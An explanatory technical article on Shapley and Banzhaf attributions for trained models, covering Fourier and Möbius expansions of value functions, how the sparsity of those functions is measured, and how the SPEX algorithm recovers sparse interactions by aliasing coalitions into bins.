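# Are the value functions of trained models sparse in the Fourier basis, and does that justify estimating Shapley values by regression?

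## What are value functions, Shapley values and Fourier interactions?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a group's payoff among its members. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players form coalitions. Machine-learning researchers use it to divide a model's output among its inputs, such as the words of a review or the columns of a medical record. An exact Shapley value depends on the model's output for every subset of the inputs. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so in practice people estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. The most accurate estimators typically fit a simpler function to the sampled outputs, often by regression, and return the Shapley values of that function, which are easy to compute exactly.

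Several recent estimators also rely on an empirical finding that, for many trained models, the function from subsets of inputs to outputs is sparse, meaning that a small number of terms called Fourier interactions reproduce most of it. To decide whether sparsity justifies estimating Shapley values by regression, we need to ask whether regression is correct even when the function is not sparse, and whether sparsity reduces the computation needed for an accurate answer.

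### Value functions and masking

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) ran the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" through a version of BERT, an early language model, trained on film reviews to classify sentiment. The model scores reviews from negative to positive, and it gives the full sentence +0.98. With a blank mask in place of "never", the score falls to −0.96.

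The same experiment works for any choice of words. Pick a subset $S$ of the six words to keep, put a mask in place of each of the others, run the model and write down the score. The rule that assigns the number $f(S)$ to each subset $S$ is the value function. Game theory supplies the rest of the vocabulary: the words are players, and a subset of players is a coalition. With $d$ players there are $2^d$ coalitions, so this short review already has 64. (Some papers let $S$ stand for the masked words instead. Here $S$ always means the words kept, and the signs in the formulas below depend on that.)

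A value function is specific to one model and one input, such as a single review. It also depends on how words are removed and which number is recorded. For sentiment, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, recorded the logit of the positive class, which is the raw score that a classifier converts into a probability. For models that write text, they measured how improbable the model's original answer becomes when part of the prompt is missing.

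Tabular data has no natural blank value to stand for a missing feature, since a patient always has some blood pressure. Instead, the model's output is usually averaged over possible values of the missing features. *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) defines $f(S)$ as the model's expected output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest are drawn at random. For its tabular benchmarks, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) approximates this expectation with 50 background rows from the data.

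Besides inputs, the players can be training examples or parts of a model. Butler and colleagues treated training images as players and defined $f(S)$ as the margin in favor of the correct answer on one test image when a classifier is trained only on the images in $S$. Each evaluation of $f$ therefore requires a training run. In another experiment, their players were attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. They set the output of every head outside $S$ to zero, and $f(S)$ was the resulting model's accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. The mathematics is the same in each case, but the amount of computation needed for one value of $f$ differs greatly.

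### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is $f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)$. When "never" joins the other five words of the review, the score rises from −0.96 to +0.98, a marginal contribution of 1.94. Its contribution to a smaller coalition may be quite different, because "never" without "fails" is a plain negative. The Shapley value averages over all the coalitions that $i$ could join:

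$$\phi_i(f)=\sum_{S\subseteq[d]\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr],$$

where $[d]$ is the set of all $d$ players. The fraction equals $1/d$ divided by the number of coalitions of size $|S|$ that lack $i$. One can read it as a lottery in two steps, which first draws a size between 0 and $d-1$, each equally likely, and then draws a coalition of that size. In the review there is only one coalition of all five other words, so the contribution of 1.94 gets weight 1/6. There are ten coalitions of two other words, and each gets 1/60. Very small and very large coalitions therefore count for more, one by one, than those in the middle.

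Shapley arrived at the formula from axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry sets out together with the result that only one formula satisfies them. The modern literature usually lists four:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $f([d])-f(\emptyset)$, the whole difference between keeping everything and keeping nothing.
- Symmetry: players that are interchangeable in $f$ receive equal values.
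- Dummy: a player that never changes $f$ receives zero.
- Linearity: the values of a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their values.

The Banzhaf value is the plain average. Each of the $2^{d-1}$ coalitions that lack $i$ has the same weight, 1/32 in the six-word review:

$$\beta_i(f)=\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq[d]\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, dummy and linearity but not efficiency, as *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) points out. Banzhaf values can add up to more or less than the output they are meant to explain, which is one reason explanation tools tend to use the Shapley value instead.

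Computing either average exactly takes many evaluations of $f$. Fumagalli and colleagues rearrange the Shapley formula so that each $f(S)$ appears once, multiplied by a weight that is positive if $S$ contains $i$ and negative if it does not. Because the weight is never zero, changing $f$ on any one coalition changes every player's Shapley value. So without further knowledge of $f$, no procedure can be exact with fewer than $2^d$ evaluations. That is about a million evaluations for 20 players and about $10^{18}$ for 60, which would take some 36 million years at a thousandth of a second each.

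The argument holds for an arbitrary $f$, but not necessarily for models with known structure. For decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the tree to compute exact Shapley values in reasonable time. If we can only query a language model through an interface, we have no such structure to use, so we have to find any regularity in its value function by sampling.

### The Fourier basis

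One way to look for regularity is to write $f$ as a sum of simple building blocks and see how many of them it takes. The Fourier basis, which many authors name after Walsh or Hadamard, uses parity functions. For a set $T$ of players,

$$\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}.$$

The parity function for $T$ equals $+1$ if the coalition $S$ contains an even number of the members of $T$, and $-1$ otherwise. For $T=\{\text{never},\text{fails}\}$, it is $+1$ when both words are present or both are absent, and $-1$ when exactly one is present, which is roughly the pattern of a double negative.

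There are $2^d$ parity functions, one for each $T$, and every value function is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights $F(T)$ are the Fourier coefficients of $f$:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq[d]}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{S\subseteq[d]}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S).$$

People also call $F(T)$ the Fourier interaction of $T$, and $|T|$ its order. $F(\emptyset)$ is the average of $f$ over all coalitions. $F(\{i\})$ is half the average of $f$ over coalitions without $i$, minus half the average over coalitions with $i$. A feature that raises the output on average therefore has a negative first-order coefficient, which explains the minus signs that follow.

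Parity functions are orthogonal, and most of their usefulness comes from this. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives the short proof. The product of $\chi_T$ and $\chi_U$ is again a parity function, that of the players belonging to exactly one of $T$ and $U$. If $T$ and $U$ differ, this set has at least one member. Adding that member to a coalition or removing it flips the sign of the product, so the coalitions fall into pairs that cancel and the average is zero. If $T=U$, the product is 1 everywhere. Squaring the expansion of $f$ and averaging over all coalitions thus leaves only the squared coefficients, a fact known as Parseval's identity:

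$$\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{S\subseteq[d]}f(S)^2=\sum_{T\subseteq[d]}F(T)^2.$$

Leaving out $T=\emptyset$ on the right gives the variance of $f$ over random coalitions. If we approximate $f$ by deleting some of its Fourier terms, the mean squared error is the sum of the squares of the deleted coefficients. The sum of squared coefficients, over all sets or over those of one order, is called spectral energy. A value function is sparse if few coefficients hold nearly all of the energy, and low-degree if those coefficients have small order. Parseval's identity weights all coalitions equally, as does the Banzhaf value, but the Shapley value does not.

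### The Möbius basis

Parity is a convenient building block but hardly an intuitive one. Game theorists more often use the AND function $u_T$, which equals 1 if all of $T$ is present in $S$ and 0 otherwise. They call it a unanimity game. The weights in this basis are the Möbius coefficients $M(T)$, also known as Harsanyi dividends:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}M(T),\qquad M(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}f(R).$$

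*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) works through the case of two players, where $f$ takes the values $\alpha$ on the empty coalition, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on the single players, and $\delta$ on the pair. The coefficients of the single players are $\beta-\alpha$ and $\gamma-\alpha$, which are what each player adds on its own. The coefficient of the pair is $\delta-\beta-\gamma+\alpha$, which is what the two players add together beyond the sum of their separate effects.

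*Learning to Understand* reports strongly negative Möbius coefficients for "never" and "fails" in the film review, and a large positive coefficient for the pair that more than offsets them. Masking "never" removes every term that contains it, including the positive pair term, so the score turns negative. A single number per word cannot represent this interaction. In *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which used the same sentence, methods that score words one at a time gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores.

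AND functions are not orthogonal, which is a drawback in practice. Whenever a large set is present, so are all its subsets, so their AND functions overlap. The Möbius transform also amplifies noise, because it adds and subtracts outputs without averaging them as the Fourier transform does. Suppose each model call carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A Möbius coefficient of order $t$ is a signed sum of $2^t$ outputs, so its noise has variance $2^t\sigma^2$, while a Fourier coefficient computed from all coalitions has noise of variance $\sigma^2/2^d$. *Learning to Understand* introduced an algorithm that looked for sparse Möbius coefficients. A year later, *SPEX*, co-written by the first author of *Learning to Understand*, reported that this algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise, and used the Fourier basis instead.

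Passing from one basis to the other takes one line of algebra. Let $x_i$ be 1 if player $i$ is present and 0 if not. Then $u_T$ is the product of the $x_i$ over $T$, and $\chi_T$ is the product of the factors $1-2x_i$. Multiplying out those factors writes each parity function as a sum of AND functions, and collecting terms gives the conversion. The reverse direction works in the same way:

$$M(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T),\qquad F(T)=(-1)^{|T|}\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{M(S)}{2^{|S|}}.$$

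Both sums run over supersets, so if $f$ has no Fourier coefficients above order $k$, it has no Möbius coefficients above order $k$, and vice versa. Having interactions of at most order $k$ is therefore a property of the function, but the number of non-zero coefficients can differ between the two bases.

### From Fourier coefficients to Shapley values

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are linear in $f$, so we can compute them for each building block of $f$ separately and add up the results.

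For the AND function $u_T$ the axioms settle the matter. Players outside $T$ are dummies and get nothing, and the members of $T$ are interchangeable and must share a total of 1, so each gets $1/|T|$. For the Banzhaf value, a member of $T$ makes a difference only when the other $|T|-1$ members are already present, which happens in a fraction $1/2^{|T|-1}$ of coalitions. Hence

$$\phi_i(f)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{M(T)}{|T|},\qquad \beta_i(f)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{M(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}.$$

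The same reasoning works for the parity function $\chi_T$. Players outside $T$ are again dummies and the members of $T$ again share equally. What they share is $\chi_T([d])-\chi_T(\emptyset)=(-1)^{|T|}-1$. This equals $-2$ when $T$ has an odd number of members, and zero when the number is even, so that even-order terms drop out. Each member of an odd-sized $T$ receives $-2/|T|$, and therefore

$$\phi_i(f)=-2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|\ \text{odd}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

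Kang and colleagues reach this formula in *SPEX* by a longer route, through the Möbius coefficients and an integral.

The Banzhaf value is simpler still. Adding $i$ to a coalition flips the sign of $\chi_T$ if $i$ belongs to $T$, so the marginal contribution is $-2\chi_T(S)$. Averaged over all coalitions without $i$, this vanishes by the cancelling argument used for orthogonality, unless $T$ has no member other than $i$. Only one term survives:

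$$\beta_i(f)=-2F(\{i\}).$$

These two formulas are why the Fourier basis matters for attribution. A Banzhaf value is a single first-order coefficient. A Shapley value also includes interactions of higher odd orders (three, five and so on), with weights that shrink as the order grows. If only a few of those coefficients are nonzero, and we know which ones and their values, we can compute a Shapley value by summing a few terms instead of summing over $2^{d-1}$ coalitions.

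Morales also expresses Shapley values through Fourier coefficients, but expands the model over its possible inputs rather than the value function over coalitions. That formula therefore includes terms of both even and odd order and has no factor of $-2$. When independent random draws fill in the absent features, any term that involves an absent feature averages to zero, so the value of a coalition $S$ is the sum of the terms whose features all lie in $S$. Möbius coefficients add up in the same way. For value functions of this kind, the Fourier terms of the model, evaluated at the input under study and grouped by the features they involve, are therefore the Möbius coefficients of $f$, and the formula in Morales is the rule $M(T)/|T|$ in other notation. A model that is sparse over its inputs then has a value function that is sparse in the Möbius basis, but that value function may still have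 many nonzero Fourier coefficients over coalitions.

### The AND of three features

For example, a model might return 1 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise.

In the Fourier transform of this function, only the full coalition contributes to the sum. There $|S\cap T|=|T|$, so

$$F(T)=\frac{(-1)^{|T|}}{8}.$$

The coefficient is 1/8 for the empty set, −1/8 for each single feature, 1/8 for each pair and −1/8 for the triple. For the full coalition, the inverse transform multiplies each coefficient by a sign that matches its own, so all eight terms are 1/8 and their sum is 1. For the empty coalition, the sum is $(1-3+3-1)/8=0$. Parseval's identity also holds. The function equals 1 on one of the eight coalitions, so the average of its square is 1/8, and the eight squared coefficients, each 1/64, also sum to 1/8.

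Two sets of odd size contain feature 1, namely $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$. The Shapley value of feature 1 is therefore

$$\phi_1=-2\left(-\frac18-\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac18\right)=\frac13,$$

and its Banzhaf value is $-2\cdot(-1/8)=1/4$. The definitions agree. Feature 1 changes the output only when it joins $\{2,3\}$. The Shapley formula gives that coalition weight $2!\,0!/3!=1/3$, and the Banzhaf formula gives it weight 1/4 as one of four. The three Shapley values add up to 1, the full output. The three Banzhaf values add up to 3/4.

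In the Möbius basis, the same function has a single term, $M(\{1,2,3\})=1$, and dividing it by 3 or by 4 gives the two values. In the Fourier basis, it has eight coefficients, all of the same size. The parity function of three features is sparser in the Fourier basis, where it has one coefficient. The conversion formula gives it eight Möbius coefficients, of sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8. The majority function, which O'Donnell uses as a first example, lies in between. If it is defined to return 1 when at least two of three features are present, its Fourier coefficients are 1/2 for the empty set, −1/4 for each single feature and 1/4 for the triple. Its Möbius coefficients are 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple.

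| Function of three features | Non-zero Möbius coefficients | Non-zero Fourier coefficients | Shapley value of each feature | Banzhaf value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Majority | 4 | 5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Parity | 8 | 1 | −2/3 | 0 |

Whether a value function is sparse depends on the basis, and the choice of basis can matter more for higher-order interactions. A single coefficient of order $t$ in either the Möbius or the Fourier basis becomes at most $2^t$ coefficients in the other. For pairs, that is at most four, so a function built from a few dozen pairs is sparse in both bases. An AND of ten features has one Möbius coefficient but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude, and any hundred of those hold less than a tenth of the energy.

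## How is the sparsity of a value function measured?

An input of 14 words has 16,384 coalitions, few enough to run a small model on every one. The Fourier transform of the results gives every coefficient exactly, and we can sort the coefficients by size and count how many make up, say, 90% of the energy. With 300 words this is impossible, so researchers fit a surrogate, a simpler function with few Fourier coefficients, to a sample of coalitions and test how well it predicts the model's output on coalitions outside the sample.

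### Faithfulness and the number of coefficients

The usual score for a surrogate $\hat f$ is its faithfulness, written $R^2$. If $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over all coalitions,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_{S}\bigl(\hat f(S)-f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_{S}\bigl(f(S)-\bar f\bigr)^2}.$$

A perfect surrogate scores 1 and a surrogate that always returns the average scores 0. Anything worse than the average scores below zero.

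Parseval's identity turns both sums into sums over coefficients. The factor $2^d$ cancels, and since $\bar f=F(\emptyset)$, the constant term drops out of the denominator:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_{T}\bigl(F(T)-\hat F(T)\bigr)^2}{\sum_{T\neq\emptyset}F(T)^2}.$$

If the surrogate keeps the constant and some other coefficients at their exact values and drops the rest, $R^2$ equals the share of the non-constant energy that it keeps. In the AND of three features, the seven non-constant coefficients have equal energy. Keeping the three first-order ones gives $R^2=3/7$, and adding the three pairwise ones gives $6/7$.

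The best surrogate with $k$ coefficients therefore keeps the $k$ largest, which is called top-$k$ truncation. For a sparse function, $R^2$ rises steeply with the first few coefficients and then flattens. For an AND of ten features, it rises linearly, by 1/1,023 with each non-constant coefficient.

In practice, a surrogate's coefficients are estimates, and their errors lower $R^2$, so the sets in the surrogate hold a share of the energy at least as large as its $R^2$. If a surrogate with 200 coefficients reaches an $R^2$ of 0.9, those 200 coefficients hold at least 90% of the function's energy, whichever fitting method found them. A low $R^2$ is harder to interpret, because the function may be dense or the method may have missed the important coefficients.

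For long inputs, $R^2$ is estimated from random masks. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 masks per input, and Butler and colleagues used 1,000. These masks must be different from the ones used to fit the surrogate, because a surrogate with as many coefficients as samples can usually match every sample exactly, even if the outputs are random numbers.

Noise in the value function also limits the $R^2$ a surrogate can reach. A surrogate cannot learn noise that is independent across coalitions, because such noise spreads evenly over all $2^d$ coefficients. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (Dickman, Cemri and colleagues, 2026) studied which positions of a protein sequence to regenerate. Its value function sampled 64 new sequences for each set of positions and took either the average or the maximum of their predicted rewards. With the same budget, the average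 tended to give a higher $R^2$, possibly because the maximum varies more from one draw to the next.

Some truncation results compare a short surrogate only with a longer one. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients matched the faithfulness of the full set they had extracted from a fitted ensemble of decision trees. If the full ensemble has an $R^2$ of 0.7, the short version also has an $R^2$ of about 0.7 and leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained.

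### Energy by interaction order

To see whether a function is low-degree, we add up the energy at each order:

$$W_k=\sum_{|T|=k}F(T)^2.$$

For the AND of three features, 3/7 of the non-constant energy is at order one, 3/7 at order two and 1/7 at order three. For the majority function, the shares are 3/4, 0 and 1/4. For the parity function, all the energy is at order three.

Measured low-degree concentration depends on whether the total energy includes the constant term. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) includes it in the total. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), which computes energy by order for the internal representations of protein models, leaves it out. If a model's log-probability averages −20 over random masks with a standard deviation of 1, the constant accounts for 400/401 of the total energy, so any function with that average and spread would look low-degree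 if the constant were included.

A function can also have low degree without being sparse. With 100 features there are 161,700 possible triples, and a given amount of third-order energy could belong to one of them or be spread across all of them.

Regression can estimate the energy at each order without a search for individual interactions. Kang and colleagues use Parseval's identity to show that the best approximation of order at most $\ell$, with all coalitions weighted equally, keeps the Fourier coefficients up to order $\ell$ and drops the rest. The $R^2$ of a well-estimated linear surrogate is therefore the first-order share of the energy, and adding every pair of features gives the combined share of orders one and two. For 60 features, the regression with pairs has 1,831 coefficients. Including all triples would add another 34,220, so the approach soon becomes impractical.

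Small changes to the mask also give information about order. The total influence is $d$ times the average, over random coalitions and random players, of the square of half the change in output when the player is added or removed. Haris and colleagues show that it equals $\sum_k kW_k$. Dividing it by the variance of $f$ gives the average order of the interactions, weighted by energy.

A related test changes many players at once. Let $S'$ be a copy of $S$ in which each player's membership flips with probability $\eta$. Then the average of $f(S)f(S')$ is $\sum_k(1-2\eta)^kW_k$, so high orders fade first, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the noise to a low-pass filter. Haris and colleagues derive a bound from the corresponding formula for real-valued inputs with Gaussian noise, and the same steps work for coalitions. If $V$ is the variance of $f$ and $C$ the covariance of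 $f(S)$ and $f(S')$,

$$\sum_{j\ge k}W_j\le\frac{V-C}{1-(1-2\eta)^k}.$$

For example, if $\eta=0.05$ and $C=0.8V$, interactions of order ten and above hold at most 31% of the energy. The bound is loose, since it would be 15% even for a purely additive function, which has no such interactions. But computing it requires only pairs of model calls and no assumption that $f$ is sparse.

### Hierarchy among the largest coefficients

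The measures so far do not describe how the important interactions relate to one another. ProxySPEX searches for interactions by fitting decision trees, which works best if large high-order coefficients come with large coefficients for their subsets. To test whether they do, Butler and colleagues take the collection $\mathcal F_k$ of the $k$ largest coefficients and compute its direct subset rate,

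$$\mathrm{DSR}=\frac1k\sum_{T\in\mathcal F_k}\frac1{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\mathbb 1\bigl[T\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal F_k\bigr].$$

For each set in $\mathcal F_k$, the inner sum counts the subsets with one player removed that are also in $\mathcal F_k$. The empty set counts as 1. Two other measures use stricter or looser versions of this test. The staircase rate is the share of sets in $\mathcal F_k$ that one can build from the empty set by adding one player at a time without leaving $\mathcal F_k$. The strong hierarchy rate is the share of sets in $\mathcal F_k$ whose subsets all belong to $\mathcal F_k$.

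The paper's example for the direct subset rate has four coefficients, those of the sets $\emptyset$, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. Removing 3 from $\{1,3\}$ leaves $\{1\}$, which is one of these sets, but removing 1 leaves $\{3\}$, which is not.

| Set | Direct subsets present | Staircase exists | All subsets present |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{1\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{2\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
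| $\{1,3\}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 7/8 | 1 | 3/4 |

Butler and colleagues report direct subset rates above 80% for two trained models. These rates are hard to judge without knowing the orders of the coefficients, because a single feature always scores 100% when the constant is in the collection. If 80 of the 100 largest coefficients are the constant and single features, the rate is at least 80%, even if none of the other 20 has a direct subset among the 100.

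The rates also depend on the basis. The AND of three features has a strong hierarchy rate of 1 in the Fourier basis, but in the Möbius basis its only nonzero coefficient is the three-way interaction, with no lower-order terms.

### Why a tiny fraction of coefficients says little

Kang and colleagues write that only about $10^{-100}$ percent of the coefficients in their surrogates are non-zero. This is not strong evidence of sparsity, because almost any surrogate for a long input would have a similarly tiny percentage. An input of 1,024 words has about $1.8\times10^{308}$ Fourier coefficients. At that length, SPEX, the algorithm behind these surrogates, used 43,008 model evaluations. A surrogate with one non-zero coefficient for every evaluation would have only a fraction $2\times10^{-304}$ of its coefficients non-zero, even if the model's outputs were random.

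The fraction mostly reflects the length of the input. It fell from 0.37 for film reviews of 8 to 15 words to about $4\times10^{-302}$ for reviews of more than 1,000 words, while the average number of coefficients fell only from 370 to 82. $R^2$ on new masks also fell, from 1.00 to 0.71. By the fraction, the longest reviews have the sparsest value functions, but the surrogates predict those value functions worst. The evidence for sparsity is the number of coefficients together with $R^2$ on new masks.

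Reporting sparsity as a fraction is more informative when every coefficient has been computed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares a language model's outputs on all $2^n$ masked versions of a prompt with a reconstruction from the top 3% or 5% of interactions, and finds little error. For ten words, 3% would be about 31 interactions. These are AND and OR interactions, which are not orthogonal, so the error can't be calculated from the sizes of the discarded terms alone. Comparing the outputs measures it directly.

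### Measuring sparsity with a method that assumes it

For a 300-word review, every statement about the spectrum depends on the algorithm that recovered it. SPEX relies on a few coefficients dominating, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail otherwise. It also recovers low-order interactions more reliably. SPEX identifies each interaction by decoding an error-correcting code, and at the setting used in their experiments, decoding is guaranteed only if the interaction's order plus the number of errors caused by noise is at most five. Decoding can therefore tolerate four errors for a single feature but none for an interaction of order five, and it cannot recover interactions of order six.

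Dickman and colleagues ran SPEX on two protein examples with a budget of 100,000 and a maximum order of five. They report that interactions of order three or less capture most of the energy, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.7. Their chart of energy by order covers only the coefficients that SPEX recovered. Up to 30% of the energy could lie in other coefficients, and the chart could not have included interactions above order five.

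The held-out $R^2$ does not have this problem, since new masks test every surrogate in the same way, whatever algorithm produced it. The hierarchy rates partly have it, because Butler and colleagues computed them from spectra that SPEX had recovered to an $R^2$ above 0.9. SPEX assumes sparsity but not hierarchy, so it was a better choice here than ProxySPEX. In their simulations, tree-based surrogates did poorly on a function made of ten random fifth-order interactions without their subsets. A tree-based method would therefore tend to miss the interactions that count against the hierarchy hypothesis.

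Evaluating the function on every coalition removes the circularity. *SBN Explorer* (2026), a study of cryptographic Boolean networks, relies on the fact that interactions of all orders can then be identified exactly. Once the outputs are available, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform calculates these interactions. It goes through the players one at a time, pairs the coalitions that differ only in that player, and replaces each pair of values with their sum and difference. As *Novel Metric based on Walsh Coefficients for measuring problem difficulty* (2022) notes, the number of steps for $N$ values grows as $N\log N$ instead of $N^2$. For 16 players, that means about a million additions and subtractions instead of four billion. Most of the compute goes to the 65,536 model calls.

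Fumagalli and colleagues could have used this method for part of their benchmark. They ran SPEX with 100,000 samples on each of eight value functions to estimate energy by order. Three of the eight have 14, 15 and 16 players, so evaluating every coalition would have taken fewer model calls and given the exact spectrum. For two of these three, a text classifier and an image classifier, they had already computed exact Shapley values by exhaustive summation.

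Exhaustive evaluation works only for a small number of players, so researchers have to choose short inputs, group words into phrases or vary only part of the input. In the image experiments of *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), blocks outside the chosen set stayed unmasked. The results therefore describe how the chosen blocks interact when the rest of the image is present, and a larger set of players could have a different spectrum. Small cases are still useful for checking a recovery algorithm, because researchers can compare its output with the true coefficients.

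### Which masks count

All these measures weight coalitions equally, so a typical test mask keeps about half the features. With 100 features, 96% of random masks keep between 40 and 60, and the chance of keeping 90 or more is about $10^{-17}$, so a test on 10,000 masks will in practice never include an input close to the original. The Shapley value instead weights coalition sizes equally, which puts a tenth of the weight on coalitions that contain at least 90 of the other 99 players.

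A surrogate can be good under one weighting and very poor under the other. For the AND of three features, the additive function that gives each feature its Shapley value, $\hat f(S)=|S|/3$, is correct for the empty and full coalitions but too high for all the others. Under equal weighting, its $R^2$ is $-19/21$, while the best constant scores $0$ and the best additive surrogate scores $3/7$.

A high $R^2$ also doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular coalition. Dickman and colleagues point this out because their method uses the surrogate to pick a single best set of positions. For example, a function of 30 players that equals 1 on one coalition and 0 on all others has $2^{30}$ Fourier coefficients of equal size, but their total energy is less than a billionth. If we add this spike to a sparse function with a variance of 1, leaving it out of the surrogate barely lowers $R^2$. The coalition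 the surrogate gets wrong could be the full input, whose prediction the attribution is supposed to explain.

As a possible remedy, Dickman and colleagues applied an exponential transformation to the value function to give high-value sets more influence on the fit. The spectrum stayed about as sparse under a mild transformation, but a strong one made it dense, with more energy at high orders, and sparse surrogates could no longer reach a high $R^2$.

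## How can a few important interactions be found without testing them all?

The direct way to find important interactions is to list every set of up to $k$ players, give each set a coefficient, and fit all the coefficients at once with a LASSO. The LASSO is a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets most of them to exactly zero:

$$\min_{\hat F}\ \sum_{\text{sampled }S}\Bigl(f(S)-\sum_{|T|\le k}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\hat F(T)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{|T|\le k}|\hat F(T)|.$$

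The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The regression becomes hard to compute at higher orders because the list of sets grows roughly as $d^k$, where $d$ is the number of players and $k$ is the maximum order. For 100 players, there are 5,051 sets up to order two, 166,751 up to order three, and about 79 million up to order five. With 25,000 sampled coalitions, the table of parity values for the fifth-order regression would have about two trillion entries.

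The bottleneck is computation rather than model calls. Butler and colleagues use a rule of thumb from compressed sensing theory, in which the number of samples needed grows with the number of important coefficients but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. We might therefore be able to collect enough samples for a fifth-order LASSO but not be able to run the regression. The regression is still practical for short inputs and low orders. Kang and colleagues include it as an option in *SPEX*, and found that parity functions typically gave more faithful surrogates than AND functions. Longer inputs need a method that doesn't list every candidate.

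### How SPEX makes coefficients collide

SPEX chooses its coalitions so that the interactions fall into a small number of bins. It gives each player a random label of $b$ bits. The label of a set of players has a 1 in each position where an odd number of its members' labels have a 1. SPEX evaluates one coalition for each of the $2^b$ strings of $b$ bits. A player is in the coalition if the number of positions where its label and the string both have a 1 is odd.

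On these $2^b$ coalitions, the parity functions of two sets are identical if the sets have the same label. A Fourier transform of the outputs cannot tell them apart, and returns one number for each label $j$, the sum of all the coefficients that carry it:

$$U(j)=\sum_{T:\ \mathrm{label}(T)=j}F(T).$$

This is called aliasing in signal processing, and it can be worked out by hand for the majority function of three players. The function's Fourier coefficients are 1/2 for the empty set, −1/4 for each single player and 1/4 for the triple. If players 1, 2 and 3 have the labels 01, 10 and 11, the four coalitions are $\emptyset$, $\{1,3\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$, and the function returns 0, 1, 1 and 1.

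| Bin | Sets in the bin | Sum of coefficients | Sum after flipping player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | $\emptyset$, $\{1,2,3\}$ | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 01 | $\{1\}$, $\{2,3\}$ | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| 10 | $\{2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 11 | $\{3\}$, $\{1,2\}$ | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The last column comes from four more coalitions, which differ from the first four only in whether player 1 is a member. This shift reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains player 1 and leaves the others unchanged. In bin 01 the sign changes, so the coefficient belongs to $\{1\}$, not $\{2,3\}$. In bins 10 and 11 the sign stays the same, which points to $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$. In bin 00 the sum changes from 3/4 to 1/4. A single coefficient could only keep its value or change sign, so this bin must hold at least two.

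A second set of labels can separate them. If we give player 3 the label 00 instead, $\{1,2,3\}$ shares a bin with $\{1,2\}$, whose coefficient is zero. We can then identify the triple, read off its coefficient, 1/4, and subtract it from bin 00 of the first labeling. This leaves 1/2, the coefficient of the empty set.

The example uses all eight coalitions, so it saves nothing. With 100 players, however, eight-bit labels sort $2^{100}$ coefficients into 256 bins. The method then depends on sparsity. Two given sets share a label with probability 1/256, so if 100 coefficients dominate the function, about 68% of them are alone in their bins. With three independent labelings, only about 3% share a bin every time. If 1,000 coefficients dominate, about 2% are alone in a given labeling and 94% are not alone in any of the three, so the method has few isolated coefficients to start from.

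The many small coefficients act as noise. By Parseval's identity, their combined energy spreads over the bins, so each bin receives about 1/256 of it. If $f$ has a variance of 1 and the small coefficients hold a fifth of it, the typical disturbance in a bin is about 0.03, so a coefficient of 0.1 stands out clearly but one of 0.02 does not.

### Reading off the members of a set

Once a bin holds one dominant coefficient, SPEX still has to identify the set of players that coefficient belongs to. We could shift one player at a time and see which shifts change the sign, but with 100 players that takes 100 shifts, each requiring another 256 coalitions.

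Fewer shifts are enough if each one flips many players. Suppose we number the players in binary, which takes seven digits, and use one shift per digit to flip every player with a 1 in that digit. If the coefficient belongs to a single player, the shifts that change its sign show which digits of that player's number are 1. If it belongs to a pair, they show only the digits in which the two numbers differ, and many other pairs differ in the same digits.

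To tell larger sets apart, SPEX takes its shifts from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. A code that can handle sets of up to $t$ players needs about $t\log_2 d$ shifts, so raising $t$ by one adds about $\log_2 d$ shifts.

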